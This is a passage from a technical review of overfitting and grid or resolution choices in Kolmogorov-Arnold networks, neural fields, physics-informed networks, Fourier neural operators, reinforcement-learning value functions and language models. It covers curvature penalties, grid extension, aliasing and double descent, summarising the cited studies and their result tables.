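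Splines can also oscillate where they have plenty of examples. In *KANs need curvature*, Bagrow (2026) trained KANs with G = 10 on sin(x + y²), which requires only a line, a parabola and a sine. The networks predicted accurately, but many of their learned curves were full of sharp kinks. Errors in one spline can cancel errors in another, so a network can be accurate even when its splines are not smooth.

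The penalty that Liu and colleagues introduced with KANs cannot prevent this. Its first term adds up the average absolute output of each spline, and its second is lower when that output is concentrated in a few connections. Bagrow points out that both depend only on average magnitudes. Between −1 and 1, for instance, sin(πx) and sin(10πx) have the same average magnitude, about 0.64, so the penalty is the same for both. Their bending energy, the integral of the squared second derivative, is about 97 for the first and 970,000 for the second.

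The pykan library also offers a penalty, off by default, on first differences between neighbouring coefficients. This penalises slope, which is the wrong target because a straight line and a zigzag can receive the same penalty. The coefficients 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 describe a line and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 a zigzag, but in both cases every first difference has size 1. Second differences distinguish the two, since they are all zero for the line and −2, 2, −2 for the zigzag.

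### A penalty on second differences

Bagrow starts from the bending energy of each learned function and reduces it to a sum over coefficients. Take a cubic spline whose knots are a distance h apart. Its second derivative is a chain of straight segments, with the value

(cᵢ₋₁ − 2cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁)/h²

at knot i. Call the second difference in the numerator dᵢ. If dᵢ has the same value d at both ends of an interval, the second derivative is d/h² throughout, and the interval contributes h · (d/h²)² = d²/h³ to the bending energy. If dᵢ switches from d to −d, the contribution is a third of that. The total bending energy is therefore at most h⁻³ Σ dᵢ², and away from the ends it is at least a third of this.

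The penalty also has to cover the fixed smooth curve added to each spline, which is called SiLU. If β is the scale of the spline and α the weight of the SiLU, the penalty is

R = Σ over connections [ Σᵢ (β dᵢ)² + 0.443 α² ],

where 0.443 is the bending energy of the SiLU itself. Training minimises the squared error plus λR. Bagrow leaves out the product of the two second derivatives, partly because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the spline and the SiLU bend in opposite directions. An earlier KAN penalty charged only the spline, so the SiLU part could bend for free.

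The formula also drops the factor h⁻³, which would otherwise make the spline term dominate the SiLU term on fine grids. As a result, the right λ depends on G. For a given smooth curve, each second difference shrinks as h² and the number of them grows as 1/h, so the sum of squares shrinks as h³. Going from G = 10 to G = 200 makes the penalty for the same curve 8,000 times smaller, so a λ tuned on a coarse grid may be much too weak on a fine one.

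Paul Eilers and Brian Marx introduced this penalty for single splines in 1996, under the name P-splines. It makes the flexibility of the fit depend on the penalty instead of the grid. In the ten-example case, a very strong second-difference penalty on 1,000 cells produces the least-squares straight line, which has about two effective parameters. Its squared test error beyond σ² is 0.002, a quarter of the error at G = 5. The difference is that large only because the target is straight, but the calculation shows that a grid with 100 times as many cells as examples need not overfit.

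A network of smooth splines can still bend sharply as a whole. If f(x) = φ₂(φ₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″ = φ₂″(φ₁) · (φ₁′)² + φ₂′(φ₁) · φ₁″.

A steep φ₁ multiplies the curvature of φ₂ by the square of φ₁'s slope, and the penalty does not account for slopes. Bagrow proves that, under some conditions on the inputs and slopes, the average curvature of the whole network is at most a constant times R. The constant contains a factor of G³, so the guarantee is loose on fine grids. A modified penalty gives more weight to splines whose curvature affects the output more. In ten paired runs at G = 200, it beat the plain version nine times, and the mean test RMSE fell from 0.026 to 0.012. The modified penalty requires estimating its weights from the training data.

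### What smoothness costs in accuracy

Bagrow tested the penalty on 14 physics formulas from the Feynman benchmark. Each network had as many hidden nodes as inputs, a grid of G = 10 and 1,024 training examples. The table shows medians over five random seeds for half of the formulas. "Standard" is the penalty on average magnitudes.

| Formula | RMSE, no penalty | RMSE, standard | RMSE, curvature | Bending, no penalty | Bending, standard | Bending, curvature |
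|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q(E + Bv sin θ) | 0.0751 | 0.0720 | 0.0560 | 112 | 100 | 37 |
| (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | 0.0013 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 | 60 | 480 | 29 |
| n₀/(exp(μB/kT) + exp(−μB/kT)) | 0.0016 | 0.0056 | 0.0018 | 52 | 2,100,000 | 20 |
| μ√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²) | 0.0038 | 0.0081 | 0.0054 | 2,340 | 2,744 | 258 |
| arcsin(n sin θ) | 0.0094 | 0.0098 | 0.0136 | 85 | 72 | 19 |
| β(1 + α cos θ) | 0.0089 | 0.0095 | 0.0161 | 95 | 76 | 20 |
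| exp(−θ²/2s²)/√(2πs²) | 0.0015 | 0.0022 | 0.0034 | 53 | 305 | 18 |

The curvature penalty gave the smoothest network on all 14 formulas, with a bending energy 1.2 to 9 times lower than with no penalty. However, its test error was higher than with no penalty on nine formulas, equal on one and lower on four. It did worst on the bell curve in the last row, where the error more than doubled. Compared with the standard penalty, the curvature penalty gave a lower error on nine of the 14 formulas. The standard penalty sometimes made the splines far rougher than no penalty did, as in the third row.

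These networks had little overfitting to prevent, since one with three inputs and G = 10 has 156 spline coefficients for 1,024 examples. All 14 formulas also shared one value of λ, so the penalty was probably stronger than some of them needed. A more basic reason for caution is Anatoli Vitushkin's theorem that some smooth functions of several variables can't be built exactly from smooth functions of fewer variables. Bagrow therefore treats smoothness as a modelling choice, worth a small loss of accuracy to people who want to read the learned curves.

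### Training on a fine grid from the start

The curvature penalty matters much more when the grid is fine. Bagrow trained a [2,5,1] network on Liu and colleagues' target, exp(sin(πx) + y²), at a fixed G = 200 with no grid extension. The network had about 3,000 spline coefficients, roughly three per example. The test RMSE ended near 0.5 with L-BFGS and no penalty, and near 0.001 with the penalty.

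Bagrow describes this as stabilising the training, though test error alone can't show whether training failed to fit the examples or produced a curve that swings widely between them. Either is consistent with what is known about fine grids. Many coefficients have few or no examples to guide them, and second differences tie these coefficients to their neighbours. Training then has a direction in which to adjust every coefficient, and the curve can't swing widely in the gaps between examples.

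The curvature penalty also helps with basis functions other than B-splines and optimisers other than L-BFGS. A FastKAN with 64 bumps per function, trained on sin(x + y²), scored R² = 0.996 with the penalty and −0.24 without it, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. With the optimiser Adam, a [2,1,1] network at G = 200 had a lower test error under the curvature penalty than under the standard one at every strength tested. With each penalty at its best strength, the network with the standard penalty stopped improving after about 1,000 passes through the data, while the one with the curvature penalty was still improving at 3,000.

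### Why grid extension acts as a smoothness rule

Bagrow notes that grid extension, which trains in stages from a coarse grid to finer ones, can still reach a lower RMSE on this target than penalised training at a fixed G = 200. It also affects the coefficients much as the penalty does. Refitting a coarse curve on a finer grid gives every new coefficient a value from that curve, including those with no examples beneath them. The coefficients without examples therefore start with small second differences, and in a single spline later training does not change them.

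In the ten-example case, the test error depends heavily on the cells' starting values. If we refine the best fit at G = 5 directly to 1,000 cells and train by gradient descent until it fits every example, training changes only the ten occupied cells, and the other 990 keep their values from the coarse fit. The squared test error beyond σ² is then 0.0083, the same as at G = 5, although the training error is zero. Starting with every cell at zero on the same grid gives 0.33.

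The refinement schedule also affects the error. If we stop to train at G = 10 on the way, the model fits all ten examples there and its error rises to 0.011. Refining to 1,000 cells afterwards changes nothing, because no training error is left to reduce. Training near the threshold can therefore make the model fit noise that later refinement doesn't remove.

Liu and colleagues used grid extension throughout and their test error still rose, so it is not complete protection. In a network with hidden layers, changing a spline in one layer shifts the inputs to splines in the next, so examples can land on parts of the grid that earlier stages never used. Liu and colleagues' training error was also still falling after P = N, so training was still reshaping the curves.

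Bagrow suggests that much of the benefit of grid extension comes from the smoothness of its coarse early stages. Southworth and colleagues point to faster optimisation as another reason, and explain why the two are related. They rewrote the splines of a KAN as sums of powers of ReLU functions, which changes the parameters but not the functions the network can represent. In this form, staged refinement brought almost no improvement over the coarse network, whereas in the B-spline form it greatly reduced the error.

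The difference comes from what gradient descent learns first. In the ReLU form, it strongly favours changes that are smooth across the grid, which the coarse network has already learned. B-splines have little of this spectral bias, so training on the fine grid adds fine detail straight away, and the smoothness has to come from the coarse stages.

Some KANs can't be trained in stages. Bagrow mentions KANs that learn from streaming data, where the program can't go back to a coarse phase, and KANs that train jointly with other components. A curvature penalty is more practical in those cases.

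### Curvature penalties in lookup KANs

Lookup KANs need such a penalty even more, because a function of two variables on a G-by-G grid has (G + 1)² coefficients. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller penalise squared second differences along both axes and add a mixed term to penalise twisting. They also adjust for uneven knot spacing. When they fitted five points on a parabola, a one-variable version of the penalty gave a sensible curve on the same 40 intervals.

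They also tested the penalty on a dataset of 7.7 million randomly distorted methane molecules. The task is to predict each molecule's energy, which stays the same if the molecule rotates or two of its hydrogen atoms swap places. The unpenalised lookup KANs overfitted on one version of the inputs, which used 31 features with the same symmetries. At G = 28, the middle layer of a network with 256 nodes per hidden layer holds about 28 million coefficients, four times the number of training molecules. The penalty stopped the overfitting, and the penalised networks were then more accurate than MLPs that used the same amount of computation.

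The other three versions lacked some of these symmetries, so the program randomly rotated the molecules or swapped their hydrogen atoms during training. Pozdnyakov and Schwaller think this explains why overfitting appeared only in the first version, where each molecule looked the same every time. Such random changes move examples into cells that would otherwise be empty.

They also use the penalty to get training started. Their first attempt, with G = 40 and 1,681 coefficients per function, was unstable. They settled on starting with an ordinary MLP, adding the spline functions under a very strong curvature penalty, and then relaxing the penalty. The functions start out almost flat or straight and gain detail gradually, much as they do in grid extension, but the grid never changes.

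Empty cells are also less likely on their grid. They rescale the inputs to each layer to mean 0 and variance 1, then place the knots close together near zero and further apart towards the extremes. If the inputs follow a bell curve, every interval along an axis gets about the same share of them.

### Movable knots, wider grids and pruning

Another approach is to let training move the knots. *Free-Knots Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a trainable shift to each knot and then sorts the knots to keep them in order. With G = 20, the free-knot network had a lower test RMSE than a standard KAN on 13 of 14 Feynman formulas, with a median reduction of about 12%. On CIFAR-10, with two hidden layers of 128 nodes, it classified 55.0% of images correctly, compared with 51.0% for the KAN.

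This is hard to attribute to the knots, because the new network also shares splines between groups of nodes, covers a wider input range and has its own smoothness penalty. Sharing splines alone greatly reduces the number of parameters. The penalty as published is doubtful because, as Bagrow points out, it adds up second derivatives without squaring them. Upward and downward bends then cancel, so a zigzag may incur almost no penalty.

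The study's clearest result came from widening the range of the grid. When Zheng and colleagues trained on STL10, another image dataset, with a grid from −1 to 1, the calculation failed for both the standard KAN and the one with movable knots. Both trained with a grid from −3 to 3, and accuracy improved further on wider ranges. Widening the range at a fixed G spreads the knots out, so the remedy was partly a coarser grid. With 20 intervals, each is 0.1 wide on a grid from −1 to 1 and 1 wide on a grid from −10 to 10.

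Pruning removes whole connections without changing the grid. Liu and colleagues, for example, pruned a [2,5,1] network to a more accurate [2,1,1] network. Bagrow's results suggest pruning after training. At G = 200 with the curvature penalty, the [2,5,1] network's test error was 10 times lower than the [2,1,1] network's with Adam and 88 times lower with L-BFGS, even though the smaller network has exactly the structure of the target. The larger network had about 3,000 coefficients for 1,024 examples and the smaller one about 600, so the network well past P = N did better in this comparison.

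## Neural fields, physics-informed networks and neural operators

Neural fields, physics-informed networks and neural operators also require a choice of resolution, and a bad choice can raise test error. None of the studies below reports a peak at the interpolation threshold. Some found overfitting when data were scarce, some found shallow U-shaped curves, and in others error mostly fell as the network grew.

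| Family | What it learns | What plays the part of P | What plays the part of N | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural fields | One scene or signal | Numbers stored in a grid or table | Pixels or X-ray readings | Overfitting at high resolution with few views |
| Physics-informed networks | The solution of one equation | Network weights | Points where training enforces the equation | Overfitting with few points; error mostly falls with network size |
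| Fourier neural operators | A map from functions to functions | Weights, which grow with the number of Fourier modes | Output values in the training pairs | Shallow U-shapes or falling error |

### How a neural field looks up a point

A neural field takes a position and returns a property of the scene there, such as colour or density. The best-known kind, the neural radiance field (NeRF), learns a scene from photographs. For each pixel, the program follows a ray into the scene, combines the colours and densities along it, and compares the result with the photograph. Researchers measure test error on views held out of training.

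Early NeRFs stored the whole scene in network weights. *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding* (2022) moved most of the parameters into grids of several resolutions. Evaluating a point takes four steps:

1. At each resolution, find the cube that contains the point, and its eight corners.
2. Convert each corner's coordinates into a row number with a fixed scrambling rule, called a hash function, and read the trainable numbers in that row of a table.
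3. Average the numbers from the eight corners, giving nearer corners more weight.
4. Join the averages from all resolutions and pass them to a small network, which returns the colour and density.

The third step is a spline of degree 1 extended to three dimensions, so each stored number affects only the cubes around its corner.

Refining a hash grid does not always add parameters. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) uses 20 grids with 16 to 512 cells per side, each with a table of about a million rows of two numbers, for up to 42 million parameters in total. The finest grid has about 134 million corners, so on average 128 corners share each row. Refining it further would make more corners share each row without adding parameters. According to *Characterizing and Optimizing the Spatial Kernel of Multi Resolution Hash Encodings* (2026), this sharing produces speckle. A grainy reconstruction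 can therefore be a sign of too few parameters as well as too many.

The role of N is easiest to see in X-ray tomography, where each reading measures the total density along one ray. If the grid stores densities directly, each reading gives one linear equation in those densities. Ten images of 256 × 256 pixels give 655,360 equations, so a cubic grid has more unknowns than equations once it reaches 87 cells per side.

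Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose the readings from a two-by-two grid give the total of each row and column. That makes four equations for four unknowns, but any one of them follows from the other three. If every total is 1, the density could be 1 in two diagonally opposite cells and 0 in the others, or 0.5 everywhere. A new reading along that diagonal would be 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

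Photographs are even more ambiguous, because a NeRF's colours can depend on the viewing direction. *Sparse Input View Synthesis* (2024) describes networks that learned the wrong shape but still matched the few training photographs by giving the same points different colours in different views.

### High resolution with few views

*NeuS2* (2022) describes both sides of a U-shaped relationship between grid resolution and error. Low-resolution grids gave smooth surfaces without detail, and high-resolution grids gave noise and artifacts. Other studies report the same problems at high resolution when there are few views. In *VGOS* (2023), grids that stored the scene directly developed holes and "floaters", which are specks of matter in empty space. *PVP-Recon* (2024) found noise and floaters when training used all the resolutions of a hash grid from the start.

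Adding dimensions makes the shortage of data worse. *Beyond Positional Encoding* (2026) tested a six-dimensional hash grid that covered viewing direction as well as position. It fitted the training views but could not interpolate between directions, so new views were much worse. With few cameras, most directions have no data, like the empty cells of a fine spline grid.

*OX-NeRF* (2026) compares a hash grid with an older encoding based on sine waves for X-ray reconstruction from ten views. The hash grid did better in every configuration except the one that had no information from other scenes and did not use current errors to choose which rays to train on. In that configuration, it had the weakest three-dimensional score in the comparison. Adding information from other scenes raised its two similarity scores from 0.65 and 0.28 to 0.95 and 0.89. Whether the same grid is the best or worst choice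 can therefore depend on what else constrains it.

Most remedies add the fine grids gradually, much as grid extension does for KANs. *NeuS2* starts with two resolutions and adds another after every 2.5% of the training steps. *Fast and accurate sparse-view CBCT reconstruction using meta-learned neural attenuation field* (2023) adds one every 100 passes through the data. *VGOS* also holds back the outer parts of its grid early in training, and penalises rough shapes and rough predicted depths.

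*Stochastic Preconditioning for Neural Field Optimization* (2025) achieves a similar effect without stages. During training, the program shifts each position by a small random amount before looking it up. On average, this trains a blurred version of the field, and the blur shrinks as the shifts get smaller. With few views, the method made a standard NeRF perform about as well as one designed for that case. ReLU fields, a simple type of grid, normally need four stages of refinement and fail completely without them, according to the same study.

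A plain grid can work well with suitable smoothing. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Grids Often Outperform Implicit Neural Representations at Compressing Dense Signals*, compared grids with neural fields that store the signal in network weights. At equal parameter counts, a regularised grid with interpolation trained faster and was at least as accurate on many tasks, including tomography and noise removal. The neural fields did better on two-valued signals such as shape outlines.

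These studies show that fine grids overfit when views are scarce, but a drop in quality from one resolution to the next is not enough to tell whether a second descent occurs. Detecting one would require testing many grid sizes and recording the training error at each.

### Satisfying an equation only where training checks it

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) learns the solution of one differential equation, often without any measured outputs. An example is the convection equation,

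∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which moves an initial shape sideways at speed β. The network takes x and t and returns u. The program calculates the network's derivatives and substitutes them into the left-hand side. The result, called the residual, is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. Training minimises the average squared residual at a set of chosen points, called collocation points, together with the errors at the starting time and at the edges.

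*Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) treats this average as an estimate of an integral over the whole domain. The estimate can be poor if the residual varies a lot between the points. Training makes this more likely because it minimises the residual at exactly those points.

A simpler equation shows how this goes wrong. Suppose u′(t) = 0 and u(0) = 1, whose solution is u(t) = 1, and the collocation points are 0.1 apart. A curve can stay at 1 until t = 0.1, fall smoothly to 0 by t = 0.2 and stay there. Its slope is zero at every collocation point, so the training error is zero, but the curve is wrong after t = 0.1. If the fall is a cubic, the residual at t = 0.15 is −15.

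Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found this pattern in trained networks. On the convection equation with β = 50, a well-known hard case, their network with four hidden layers of 128 units (about 50,000 parameters) returned zero over most of the domain. The residual dipped at the collocation points and was large between them. Training loss fell, but the loss at 10,000 fresh random points stayed high.

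Other researchers had blamed such failures on limited numerical precision, and had solved the wave equation on a grid of 10,201 points by switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. When Andersen and Matsubara cut the grid to 144 points, the 64-bit network failed too. The same network succeeded on the 144 points when they added a penalty to the training objective.

Their method penalises the squared gradient of the residual at each collocation point. In the example above, the residual is zero at t = 0.1 but its gradient there is −600, so the penalty detects the slide. Unlike a curvature penalty on a spline, this penalty is zero at the true solution, where the residual is zero everywhere and therefore flat. The table compares the penalised network with an earlier 64-bit method that had no penalty. The errors are mean absolute errors relative to the size of the solution.

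| Equation | Points, no penalty | Error | Points, with penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 10,403 | 0.0059 | 800 | 0.000005 |
| Reaction | 10,403 | 0.027 | 456 | 0.00001 |
| Wave | 10,504 | 0.0080 | 444 | 0.0004 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10,504 | 0.016 | 4,396 | 0.0001 |

The two methods may differ in more than the penalty, so the table does not isolate the penalty's effect. The paired runs on 144 points are better evidence that the penalty itself matters. Ordinary weight decay also prevented the failure on the convection equation, though training took longer and the test loss stayed higher.

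Some failures seem to have come from unfinished training instead of overfitting. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution has sharp boundaries, the 32-bit network had a large residual at both the collocation points and fresh points, and switching to 64-bit numbers fixed this. Comparing the residual at the two sets of points distinguishes the two problems without requiring the true solution.

### Network size against number of points

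By the counting rule, Andersen and Matsubara's network was past the threshold in all these tests. It had about 113 parameters per point on the small wave grid, where it failed when trained without a penalty. The earlier method succeeded on the dense grid, where a network of that size would have about five parameters per point. Success therefore did not require fewer parameters than points. Their tests changed only the number of points, so they did not measure how error depends on network size.

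*Validation of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in a One-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Inverse Problem* (2026) varied network size and the number of measurements in separate sweeps. The task was to reconstruct waves in a magnetised fluid from some measurements and the governing equations. Error generally fell as the network gained layers or units. Reaching a relative error of about 0.1 took roughly five measurements per wave-crossing time when the waves had one frequency, and 20 when they had three. This pattern is closer to the sampling rule for a signal than to a match between the number of parameters (P) and the number of data points (N).

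The placement of the points also matters. *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) repeated training 30 times for each number of points and counted a run as successful if its mean squared error was below 0.01. With about 20 points on a regular grid, almost every run succeeded, but with 20 random points most failed. Random points leave larger gaps in which a wrong solution can go undetected. A penalty on the residual's gradient gave a usable prediction from only 12 points.

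Adding collocation points does not always reduce error. In *Learning without Data* (2021), which simulated power systems, using 1,000 points instead of 50 lowered the maximum error but slightly raised the typical error. The cause is unknown, though the extra points may have made training harder. This rise in error with more points resembles double descent, but comparing typical and maximum errors is not enough to locate a peak.

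### Fourier modes as a parameter grid

A neural operator learns a map from one function to another, such as from the state of a fluid now to its state a second later. Each training example is a pair of functions, recorded as values on a grid. The most widely studied type, the Fourier neural operator (FNO), treats each function as a sum of waves. A wave that completes k cycles across the domain is called Fourier mode k. Each layer works as follows:

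1. Split the input into its modes.
2. Keep the K lowest modes and discard the rest.
3. Multiply each remaining mode by its own trainable matrix.
4. Turn the result back into values on the grid, add a simple transformation of the layer's input, and apply a fixed nonlinear curve.

K corresponds to a KAN's grid size, G. A larger K lets the layer represent finer detail and adds parameters. In two dimensions, the number of matrices grows as K² (*Isotropic Fourier Neural Operators*, 2026). The counterpart of N is harder to define, because one pair of functions supplies thousands of output values, and neighbouring values are usually similar.

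In *Incremental Spatial and Spectral Learning of Neural Operators for Solving Large-Scale PDEs*, George, Zhao and colleagues (2022) warn that a large K can lead an FNO to fit high-frequency noise. They trained FNOs with four values of K on several problems. The Navier–Stokes columns below come from a test with few examples, and the other columns use all the available data. Darcy flow is seepage through porous ground, and Kolmogorov flow is a type of turbulence.

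| K | Parameters for Navier–Stokes (millions) | Navier–Stokes, training loss | Navier–Stokes, test loss | Burgers, test loss (thousandths) | Darcy, test loss (ten-thousandths) | Kolmogorov, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.140 | 0.618 | 0.576 | 0.479 | 0.133 |
| 30 | 5.76 | 0.119 | 0.638 | 0.499 | 0.449 | 0.068 |
| 60 | 23.0 | 0.088 | 0.644 | 0.518 | 0.485 | 0.049 |
| 90 | 51.8 | 0.114 | 0.645 | 0.540 | 0.489 | 0.046 |

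George and colleagues conclude that FNOs with many modes overfit and perform poorly on test data, but the measured increases in test loss are small. On Navier–Stokes, an 81-fold increase in parameters raised the test loss by 4%, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. On Burgers and Darcy, the loss follows a shallow U-shape with its minimum at K = 30, and the later rises of 8% and 9% are also about as large as the variation between runs. On Kolmogorov flow, which has a lot of fine detail, the loss kept falling, though in a closer sweep of nine values it was lowest at K = 90 and 8% higher at K = 120.

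None of these curves has a peak. The training loss on Navier–Stokes never came near zero, so those networks, despite their size, did not reach the interpolation threshold in the zero-error sense. The runs also used weight decay, which can flatten a peak, and a narrow peak could have fallen between the four widely spaced values of K.

To avoid choosing the number of modes K in advance, George and colleagues developed an incremental FNO. It starts with one mode in use and five in reserve, and adds another whenever the modes in use hold less than 99% of the total squared weights across both groups. With few examples, this lowered the test loss on Navier–Stokes to 0.589, and on Kolmogorov flow from 0.139 to 0.129. With all the data, a fixed K = 30 was still better on Burgers and Darcy. The method resembles grid extension, but each new mode's weights start at random values, whereas a refined spline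 starts from the coarse curve.

### A finer grid without more parameters

An FNO trained on a 16 × 16 grid can run on a 128 × 128 grid because its weights are tied to Fourier modes rather than grid points. This is called zero-shot super-resolution when it involves no further training, and *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) presents it as a natural use of FNOs. The finer grid is used only for evaluation. It adds no parameters and leaves the fitted weights unchanged, so crossing the interpolation threshold cannot explain a rise in error.

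Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, measured how much the error rises. They trained FNOs for Darcy flow at four resolutions and tested each one at all four. The table gives mean squared errors in ten-thousandths, averaged over three random seeds.

| Trained at | Tested at 16 | Tested at 32 | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 |
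|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Each network did best at its training resolution. The error also rose on coarser grids, so each network had become specific to the grid spacing it was trained on.

Sakarvadia and colleagues attribute much of the failure to aliasing, in which a grid records a fast wave as a slower one. On 16 evenly spaced points, a cosine wave with 10 cycles has the same values as one with 6. An FNO's nonlinear activation functions create waves too fast for the grid even when the data contain none. Squaring a 5-cycle wave, for example, produces a 10-cycle wave. On 16 points, the next layer receives this as a 6-cycle wave, and training fits the weights to that input. On 32 points, the layer receives the true 10-cycle wave, which doesn't match the input its weights were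 fitted to.

Their experiments suggest that aliasing inside the network is only part of the cause. They first removed all waves above 8 cycles from the data, so that only the grid spacing changed between training and testing, but the networks still produced false high-frequency detail. They then replaced the activation functions with versions designed to prevent aliasing, and the failure remained.

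Untrained weights are another possible cause of the false detail. A 16-point grid can't represent waves above 8 cycles, so training on it never adjusts the weights an FNO has for higher modes. A finer grid brings these weights into use, and they are then like spline coefficients that had no training examples in their range. But when Sakarvadia and colleagues varied the limit from 8 modes to 64, the false detail appeared at every setting. They conclude that data at a new resolution is unlike anything in the network's training data.

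Subedi and Tewari (2026) pointed out in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* that if the output functions can vary arbitrarily between the training grid points, no method can predict the missing values, however many examples it has. They demonstrated this with outputs whose sign was fixed at random at each grid point. An FNO trained on 128 points had a relative error of 0.007 on that grid, 0.96 on 256 points and 1.23 on 512. Guessing the unseen signs at random would give errors of about 1.00 and 1.22 on the two finer grids.

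Smooth outputs remove this obstacle. Subedi and Tewari proved that, on evenly spaced grids, the mean squared error on any finer grid is at most twice the error on the training grid plus a term that depends on smoothness. This bound is the same however fine the test grid is. If the true and predicted outputs both have bounded slopes, doubling the number of training grid points per side cuts the smoothness term to a quarter. Shocks violate this slope assumption, and on a version of the Burgers equation with shocks, the relative error rose from 0.058 on the training grid of 128 points to 0.161 on 256 points and 0.205 on 512, with the largest errors near the shocks.

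Sakarvadia and colleagues got the best results by training on several resolutions at once, which gives up the zero-shot goal. Most of the training examples can be coarse. For Darcy flow, a mixed training set took up 0.02 gigabytes, compared with 0.54 for one entirely at the highest resolution, and training took 0.05 hours instead of 0.33. Adding a penalty for violating the physical equation made the predictions worse. One design prevented aliasing by restricting the network to a fixed band of frequencies, but the network then could not predict the finer detail that the finer grid was meant to capture.

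## Value functions, language models and diffusion models

Networks without a grid can also overfit, but not always with a peak at the interpolation threshold. Value functions, which predict future rewards in reinforcement learning, can show double descent. Language models trained repeatedly on the same text usually get worse gradually, and diffusion models, which generate images, eventually reproduce their training images. Stronger regularisation prevents most of the damage to value functions and language models, but diffusion models need more training images or an earlier end to training.

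### Learning values from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. For example, if the agent stays in one state forever and collects a reward of 1 at every step, the value of that state at γ = 0.95 is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20. A value function maps each state to its value.

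The training data for a value function contain transitions but not the values themselves. Each transition consists of a state s, a reward r and the next state s′. The true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Temporal-difference learning therefore moves its estimate V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′), in which V(s′) is also an estimate.

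Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) calculates the end point of this process directly. Write V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) holds P fixed features and w their weights. LSTD looks for weights that least squares would return unchanged if the targets were calculated from those same weights. With a ridge penalty λ, this gives P linear equations:

Σᵢ φ(sᵢ) [rᵢ + γ w·φ(sᵢ′) − w·φ(sᵢ)] = λw.

The bracketed term is the Bellman error of one transition. The mean of its square over the collected transitions corresponds to training error. The true Bellman error corresponds to test error and covers all states, including those the agent never visited.

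### A peak at the number of visited states

*On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) reports that the true Bellman error peaks when P equals the number of distinct states visited. The number of transitions matters less, because a second visit to a state adds no new direction in feature space. In Taxi, a small simulated taxi game, 5,000 transitions covered 310 of 356 states. With random features and almost no penalty, the true error peaked near P = 310 and then fell. The error on the collected transitions was already close to its minimum there and barely changed afterwards.

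Brellmann and colleagues also tested a 20 × 20 gridworld and an artificial process with 500 states. In the gridworld, changing γ from 0 to 0.99 had little effect on the peak. At γ = 0 the problem is ordinary regression on the rewards, so the peak probably comes from least squares rather than from estimated targets.

Their theory lets the number of visited states, the length of each state's description and P grow together in fixed ratios. The discounted next state makes the central matrix asymmetric, so they could not use standard random-matrix results and had to prove new ones. The resulting formulas contain correction terms for the finite ratio of parameters to visited states. In Taxi, one of these terms drops from about 10⁷ below the threshold to about 10 above it when the penalty is tiny. Although the formulas describe infinitely large problems, they closely matched averages over 30 simulations.

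A stronger ridge penalty removed the peak, and so did visiting every state. In the artificial process, the peak shrank as coverage rose from 86% to 99.8% of the states, and vanished at 100%. Full coverage leaves no unseen states where the fitted function could be wrong, much as a spline is less likely to err when every grid cell contains examples.

These results cover fixed features and an agent that chooses actions by a fixed rule. The evidence is much weaker for deep networks that also learn how to act. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary signs of double descent in five networks trained on the simple game Frozen-Lake. They tracked policy entropy, which is high when the agent acts almost at random and zero when it always chooses the same action in a given state. One network's entropy fell, rose after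 about 3,500 episodes and fell again.

Entropy does not measure test error, because an agent can be certain of a bad action. A rise in entropy may also only mean that the agent is exploring. Veselý and colleagues avoided the temporal-difference loss because it can rise during successful learning, as the agent reaches new states. They plan to test agents in unfamiliar environments, which would measure generalisation directly.

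### Why one pass over fresh text is safe

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Here N is the number of distinct tokens in the training text.

In a single pass over fresh text, every token is new when the model predicts it. The training loss at each step therefore also estimates the test loss, and no gap can develop between them. Training never revisits an example to remove the remaining error.

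The text is also far too large to memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random token sequences, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A sequence of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits, so a model with 6.9 million parameters can store about 36,000 such sequences, or one token for every three parameters.

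At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention one trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.002 bits of storage per token. Even a good language model needs a few bits to encode a token of ordinary text, so this model could memorise less than a thousandth of its training data.

Small language models trained for a long time on limited text showed double descent. With model size fixed, test loss rose as the dataset's size in bits approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. This peak in test loss is therefore possible in language models, but ordinary training on fresh text stays far from the conditions that produce it.

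### Damage from a small repeated share

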